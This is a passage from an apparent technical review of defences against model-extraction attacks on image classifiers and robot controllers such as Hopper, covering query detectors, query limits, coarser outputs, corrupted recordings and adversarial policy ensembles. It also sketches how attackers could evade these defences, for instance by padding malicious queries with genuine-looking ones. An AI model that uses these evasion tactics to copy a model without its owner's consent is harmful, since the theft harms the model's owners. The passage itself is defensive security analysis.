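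More recent evidence also counts against PRADA. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set PRADA's threshold to accept 95% of harmless queries. At that setting, PRADA accepted about 95% of malicious queries in three of five tests, and 70% and 18% in the other two.

Their own detector did much better. It keeps a client's last 16 or 32 queries and compares their means and covariances, class by class, with those of the training data. If the difference is too large, it returns a random label. At the same threshold, it accepted less than 5% of the malicious queries in all five tests, and less than 6% when the harmless images also differed somewhat from the training data.

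A similar detector for controllers could compare a client's recent states with the operating distribution. It could catch impossible combinations that lie inside the box, and it would probably recognise a poor starting guess at once. But Mei and colleagues' method treated 5% of harmless queries as malicious. At that rate, a controller that acts 125 times a second would take about six random actions per second. They also report a delay of up to 5 milliseconds per query, more than half the time between Hopper's readings.

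An attacker can evade this detector too, by mixing genuine-looking queries with others so that the recent average looks normal. If 10% genuine-looking queries are enough, each one can hide nine others. An attacker with a short recording of a controller has thousands of genuine examples to use, although Mei and colleagues argue that attackers have few.

The order of the queries might give an owner a better test. Hopper's torso turns by only 0.08 radians between readings at 10 radians per second, the highest angular velocity the simulator reports. Two successive states drawn from the standard starting guess would have torso angles that close less than 5% of the time. A detector could check every input this way and compare each new state with the one the last action should have produced.

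An attacker without access to the environment would struggle to fake such a sequence. None of these studies tests this kind of check, and it could wrongly flag lost readings or a sudden collision as an attack.

### Limits on queries and coarser answers

Limiting the number of queries works only if the attacker needs far more queries than a genuine client sends. A real Hopper would send the 5 million queries that *Stealthy Imitation* needed in about 11 hours, so a limit that stopped the attack would also stop the machine. The same limit would be very effective for a controller that acts once a minute, because 5 million queries would take over nine years. An attacker with several accounts could finish sooner, and a more efficient attack would need fewer queries.

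The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes a general trade-off between protecting a model and serving its users well, which also applies to giving coarser answers. *ES Attack* tested rounding the probabilities that image classifiers returned. The attacker's copies lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on three of four tasks and became more accurate on the fourth. Returning only the highest probabilities lowered their accuracy by 4 and 11 points on two tasks but did not reduce it on the others.

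Hiding the probabilities completely doesn't prevent copying. Mei and colleagues cite an attack that used only labels and reached about 93% of the target's performance on two sets of photographs. Juuti and colleagues found that full probabilities barely improved a copy's agreement with the target, but made adversarial perturbations built with the copy more likely to fool the target. Coarser answers may therefore protect a classifier better against being fooled than against being copied.

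The controllers in the *Stealthy Imitation* experiments already return only an action, but their owners could round it. Rounding each torque to the nearest 0.1 changes it by at most 0.05, and a surrogate trained on many neighbouring states could probably still learn the controller's smooth behaviour. Much coarser rounding would hide more but could make the machine jerk.

Returning only the two extreme actions would defeat the published attack's pruning step, but the attacker could simply leave that step out.

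### Why recordings get around these defences

An attacker who learns from recordings sends no queries, so the owner has none to detect, limit or answer falsely. The recordings already show the operating distribution, and rounding the actions would change the recordings only slightly.

The owner can corrupt recordings before releasing them, but this didn't reliably weaken the attack in Fan and colleagues' tests. Corruption helped most on the circular drone course, but there it also made the recordings much less useful to honest users. Controllers trained to imitate the corrupted recordings earned between −6 and 387 points, compared with 740 for those trained on clean recordings. An attacker could also switch to recordings of another controller that does the same task.

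Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, tried to make the behaviour itself hard to copy. They trained two controllers for the same task and picked one at random for each run. Each can complete the task alone, but an observer who doesn't know which one is active learns a mixture of their actions. Training rewards the pair for doing well and penalises it when the mixture does well.

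A test of this method used a grid of 10 by 10 cells, where each step towards a goal lost one point. The best possible controller averaged −9 points, the owner's pair of controllers averaged −15.27, and a clone trained on a million recorded steps averaged −45.18. The protection therefore made the owner's controllers take about 70% more steps than the best possible controller. An observer who considers several steps at once might work out which controller is active. Even if the method worked for a machine like Hopper, the recordings would still show which states it visits.
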